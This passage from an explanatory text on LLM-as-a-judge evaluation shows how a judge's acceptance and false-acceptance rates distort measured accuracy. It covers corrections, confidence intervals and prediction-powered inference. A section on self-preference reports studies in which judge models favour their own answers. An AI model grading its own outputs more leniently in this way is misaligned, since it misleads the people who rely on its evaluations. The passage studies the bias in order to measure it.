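The first figure is converted from the graders' rate of agreement with the majority. If each of three graders agrees with the majority on 98.5% of answers, one of them dissents on 4.5%, and any given pair disagrees on 3%. Because the tasks differ, the table cannot show how much of the difference is due to the material. But the order is as expected, since looking up a fact leaves more room for disagreement than comparing an answer with a reference.

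Agreement between raters also doesn't reveal errors they share. Of the 30 facts that Min and colleagues re-examined, three had been marked unsupported only because of a rater's mistake, typically when the fact was missing from the person's own page. For example, one biography correctly said that Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of the newspaper *Românul*, but only the newspaper's page mentioned it.

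Only the financial professionals in *No Free Labels* were specialists among these raters, and they graded answers in their own field. None of the four studies had specialists and lay people grade the same answers, or had the same people grade with and without a source. The effect of a source on how people grade free answers is therefore still unmeasured. The closest evidence comes from the two-choice experiments with naive human judges.

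## How a judge's errors change the measured accuracy

The accuracy that an evaluator reports is the share of a model's answers that the judge accepts. It depends on three quantities: the true accuracy p, the true-acceptance rate s (the share of correct answers that the judge accepts) and the false-acceptance rate f (the share of wrong answers that it accepts). Correct answers contribute s·p to the score and wrong answers contribute f·(1 − p), so the measured accuracy is

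m = s·p + f·(1 − p).

The lighthouse example at the start used the special case f = 0. The table applies the full formula to an invented model that answers correctly 40% of the time. The middle columns are percentages of all answers.

| Judge | s | f | Correct and accepted (%) | Wrong and accepted (%) | Measured accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.97 | 0.02 | 38.8 | 1.2 | 40 |
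| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.40 | 38.0 | 24.0 | 62 |
| Strict | 0.70 | 0 | 28.0 | 0 | 28 |

The balanced judge gets the score exactly right because the 1.2% of answers it wrongly accepts cancel the 1.2% it wrongly rejects. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the same judge would report 87.5%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the errors of an imperfect judge cancel only at a true accuracy of

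f / (f + 1 − s).

A judge's errors cancel out at one level of true accuracy. The judge overrates models below this level and underrates models above it. For the lenient judge the level is 89%, so it overrates almost every model.

Pretrained models often have a low p on questions about rare facts. Most of their answers are then wrong, so f affects the measured accuracy much more than s does. If 5% of a model's answers were right, the measured accuracy under the lenient judge would still be 43%.

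### Recovering the true accuracy

Solving the formula for p gives

p = (m − f)/(s − f).

For the lenient judge, the corrected accuracy is (0.62 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40) = 0.40. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It has the same form as the earlier formula for a floor and a ceiling, because f is the score of a model that is always wrong and s is the score of one that is always right.

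The denominator, s − f, is Youden's J, which measures how well the judge separates correct answers from wrong ones. It equals the probability P_c in Thakur and colleagues' model of a judge, and twice the judge's balanced accuracy minus 1.

The correction becomes unstable as s approaches f, because it divides by s − f, and dividing by a small number magnifies every error. Suppose a judge has s = 0.60 and f = 0.50. For the model that is right 40% of the time, the measured score should be 54%. If chance raises that score to 57%, the estimate of p rises to 70%. If the score falls to 51%, the estimate drops to 10%. With the lenient judge, the same 3-point errors would move the estimate by about 5 points.

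Errors in the rates have a similar effect. If the true f is 0.50 but the evaluator uses 0.53, the estimate falls from 40% to 14%. When s equals f, the judge accepts the same share of every model's answers, so its score contains no information about accuracy. The formula therefore requires s to be greater than f, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also states.

### When the less accurate model scores higher

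If s and f are the same for two models, the gap between their measured scores is (s − f) times the true gap. The lenient judge would shrink a 10-point lead to 5.5 points but would still rank the models correctly. If s or f differs between the models, the ranking can reverse. In this example, s is 0.95 for both models.

| | True accuracy (%) | f | Measured accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 0.30 | 56 |
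| Model B | 45 | 0.15 | 51 |

A judge might accept more of one model's wrong answers than another's because they are more fluent. Without a reference answer, a judge could easily accept "Oskar Dell, who also built the harbour wall" as the designer of the Verrin lighthouse, but would reject a response that only lists new quiz questions. This can distort comparisons between a pretrained model and its post-trained version, since the post-trained version's mistakes are more likely to look like answers.

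Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, reasoning before each answer. The judge received the question and the reasoning, without the final answer letter, and assessed whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. It had no reference answer, but Fiedler used the answer key to calculate its error rates. The table shows the results on biology questions with Mistral Large as the judge.

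| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy (%) | 76.6 | 71.8 |
| s | 0.746 | 0.988 |
| f | 0.652 | 0.605 |
| Measured accuracy (%) | 69.9 | 82.6 |

Gemma 3 was 4.8 points ahead of Qwen but appeared to be 12.7 points behind. Here the reversal comes mainly from s, because the judge rejected about a quarter of Gemma 3's correct answers and almost none of Qwen's. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also accepted 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct answers, so the cause may lie in the responses. Perhaps some contained too little reasoning to judge once the answer letter was removed.

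On engineering questions, Mistral Large marked 36% of Gemma's wrong answers as correct, compared with 20% of Qwen's. This helped turn Gemma's true lead of 1.2 points into a measured lead of 9.3. On law questions, the same judge greatly overrated both models, but its errors happened to cancel, so it measured a gap of 2.5 points against a true gap of 2.6. A correct gap therefore does not show that either score is right.

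### Judges that share the model's mistakes

A judge can also accept a wrong answer because it makes the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models make the same mistake on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models answering questions with up to ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

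Models from the same company or with the same architecture chose the same wrong answer more often. So did pairs of accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. But models can easily agree more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. A mistake in the answer key would also make models that agree on the truth appear to share an error.

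A judge that accepts only answers matching its own raises f whenever it makes the same mistake as the model. Suppose the judge is wrong on half of the questions that the model gets wrong. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those shared failures, f is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If they do so on 30%, f is 0.15. These are the two values of f that reversed the ranking of models A and B.

Kim and colleagues tested this kind of judge by replacing the answer key with one model's own answers. Judges overrated models that were less accurate than they were, especially models from the same provider. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a correct answer wrong when its own answer is incorrect. A post-trained model is likely to overrate the pretrained model it was built from, since the two share pretraining text and the post-trained model is probably better at answering questions.

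The experiment may overstate the effect for short free answers, because these can be wrong in many different ways and the two models that Tan and colleagues compared shared few self-consistent errors. A real judge also reads the answer, which may change its judgment, and a judge given a reference answer needs to rely less on its own answer to the question.

Different types of judge may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model. The study could not determine why, though disagreement among the human raters may explain some of these errors.

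### Self-preference

A judge shows self-preference if it rates its own answers higher than equally good answers from other models. For factual questions, this means s or f is higher when the judge grades its own answers.

A judge that picks its own answer may be right, or may be unable to tell which answer is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures self-preference as how much more often a judge favours its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer from another model.

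Results differ between studies. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. Qwen did so even though its answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements. Telling judges which model had written each answer reduced the effect by about 8%, so hiding the names does little to prevent it.

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared judges with human annotators and with control judges. They found self-preference in nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a model from its own family. The preference was strongest for overall quality and naturalness, two of their five criteria, so the result is less worrying for a judge that only has to check a fact.

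By contrast, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that apparent self-preference disappeared in a controlled comparison. Before the controls, three of ten judges scored their own answers significantly higher and two scored them significantly lower. In Fiedler's biology results, Gemma 4 rejected a quarter of Gemma 3's correct answers, so a related judge is not always lenient.

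Giving the judge a reference answer limits how much it can favor its own answers. In the MSQA test, the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also scored highest, with 67.9% of its answers marked correct against 55.1% for GPT-5.5. Chen and colleagues found a 2% error rate when Gemini graded its own answers, which could explain only a small part of this 12.8-point lead.

### Estimating the error rates from human labels

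Evaluators usually have to estimate s and f, which they do by having people label a sample of answers as correct or wrong and having the judge grade the same answers. Suppose people label 200 answers from the invented model and find 80 correct. The lenient judge accepts 76 of these 80, so s = 0.95, and 48 of the 120 wrong answers, so f = 0.40. It also accepts 620 of 1,000 unlabelled answers, so m = 0.62 and the corrected estimate is 40%.

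This estimate is uncertain because m, s and f all come from samples. Lee and colleagues combine the three sources of uncertainty in the standard error

SE = √[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/n₀ + p²·s(1 − s)/n₁] / (s − f),

where n is the number of unlabelled answers, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the labelled sample. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side. (Their full method also adjusts the rates slightly, which makes the interval more reliable for small samples.)

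In the example, the interval is 40% ± 11.5 points. Even if the judge graded an unlimited number of extra answers, the margin would only fall to about 10 points, because s and f would still be uncertain. An evaluator who ignored the judge's errors would report 62% ± 3 points, which is far from the true value. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true accuracy, while corrected ones did so about 95% of the time.

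The number of labels needed depends on the judge and the score. In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels make the interval less than 10 points wide. But m equals f in that example, so the estimated accuracy is zero and the interval extends only upward. Their intervals for real comparisons of chatbots were 18 to 27 points wide.

The 200 human labels alone would give 40% ± 6.8, which is more precise than the corrected estimate. The correction uses the labels only to estimate s and f, not as direct evidence that 80 of the 200 answers were correct. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge equally good at recognising correct and wrong answers can improve on human labels only if s − f is at least about 0.71, even with unlimited unlabelled answers. None of the seven judges they tested on the chatbot comparisons met the condition for improving on human labels, though GPT-4.1-mini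 met it on an easier benchmark.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses both the human labels and the judge's verdicts to estimate accuracy. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as combining a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one. If people mark a share h of the labelled answers correct, and the judge accepts a share m_L of those same answers, the estimate is

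p = h + λ(m − m_L).

The original method sets λ to 1. A refinement called PPI++ chooses the λ that gives the most precise estimate. If the judge is useless, λ is close to 0 and the estimate relies on the human labels.

Suppose that 84 of the 200 labelled answers (42%) are correct and the judge accepts 130 (65%). It accepts 62% of the unlabelled answers, which suggests that the labelled sample happens to have a slightly higher share of correct answers than the rest. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 0.42 + 0.5 × (0.62 − 0.65) = 40.5%.

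The table compares the methods for a true accuracy of 40%, with 200 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled answers. The margins assume that the samples match the true rates exactly.

| Method | Balanced judge (%) | Lenient judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected score | 40 ± 3.0 | 62 ± 3.0 |
| Human labels alone | 40 ± 6.8 | 40 ± 6.8 |
| Inverted formula | 40 ± 3.9 | 40 ± 11.5 |
| PPI++ | 40 ± 3.4 | 40 ± 5.9 |

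PPI++ does better than the inverted formula with both judges, especially the lenient one. Fiedler reports that simulations in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) showed the same pattern.

The drawback of the original method is that the labelled answers must represent the model under test. Suppose the labels come from another model that is right 70% of the time. The lenient judge would accept 78.5% of that model's answers, and the original method would estimate 0.70 + 0.62 − 0.785 = 53.5% for a model whose true accuracy is 40%. The inverted formula would still give 40%, as long as s and f were the same for both models. Lee and colleagues prefer the inverted formula for this reason.

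In Fiedler's biology results, the judge's error rates differed between the two models. Gemma was 4.8 points ahead of Qwen, but the uncorrected scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with error rates measured on Qwen widened that deficit to 33 points. With separate rates for each model, the inverted formula estimated a gap near zero, but the interval ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points. The judge's s − f was only 0.09 for Gemma, and no correction worked well.

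For a single pretrained model, the safest choice is therefore PPI++ with labels for a random sample of that model's own answers. A comparison needs a separate labelled sample for each model. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates with confidence intervals, and making a weaker claim if s − f is low or differs between the models. All these methods treat the human labels as the truth, so if people label answers using an incomplete reference list, the corrected score will be wrong.

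### Repeating the judge

A judge may give different verdicts on the same answer in different runs. This variation is noise, and averaging over many runs reduces it. Bias is the error that remains in the average. If the lenient judge graded every answer a hundred times, its average score would still be about 62%.

A majority vote over the runs can change s and f, but it doesn't always improve them. If a judge accepts an answer in 70% of runs, a vote over three runs accepts it 78% of the time, whether or not the answer is correct.

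A judge's verdicts can vary substantially between runs. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three judges three times each on the same material, asking them to compare chatbot conversations and to check whether summaries were consistent with their source articles. When comparing conversations, Qwen3-32B, the most consistent judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

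| Judge | Balanced accuracy, one run (%) | Majority of three runs (%) | Sampling switched off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

Voting added 1 to 3 points. Switching off sampling, which is meant to make a judge give the same verdict each time, made the judges slightly less accurate.

A judge can also be very consistent while agreeing poorly with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two judges scored 300 answers by a small GPT-2 model from 0 to 100, three times each. Only a fifth of the questions tested factual knowledge. Llama 3 8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average score from nine people were only 0.28 and 0.34, and they scored answers 23 and 9.5 points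 too high on average. The people's scores had an average correlation of 0.97 with each other, so human disagreement does not explain the judges' poor agreement with them.

Fiedler's second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also ranked the two models in the wrong order on biology, even though it was so consistent in preliminary tests that he ran it only once per answer. A good explanation doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges can give reasons that support their verdicts even when people disagree with those verdicts.

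Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much shared mistakes weaken a panel of judges, using pairs of responses where one was known to be better. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their average error rate is about as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Ten judgements per pair from five small open models, each used with two prompts, had ρ = 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had ρ = 0.56 and were worth about 1.4, even though they came from different companies.

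This number measures how independent the judgements are, not how accurate they are. A majority vote was right on 93% of pairs for the three stronger judges and 60% for the ten weaker judgements, counting ties as errors. But treating correlated votes as independent makes a result look more certain than it is. In one set of simulated comparisons, 28% produced a significant difference only when the analysis counted every vote as a separate observation.

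A statistical model of judges' ratings can pass its diagnostic checks even when the judges share a bias. Guerra and colleagues fitted such a model to the ratings of six judges, and it passed although the judges struggled to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The researchers discovered the problem only by testing the judges on answers already known to be correct or wrong.
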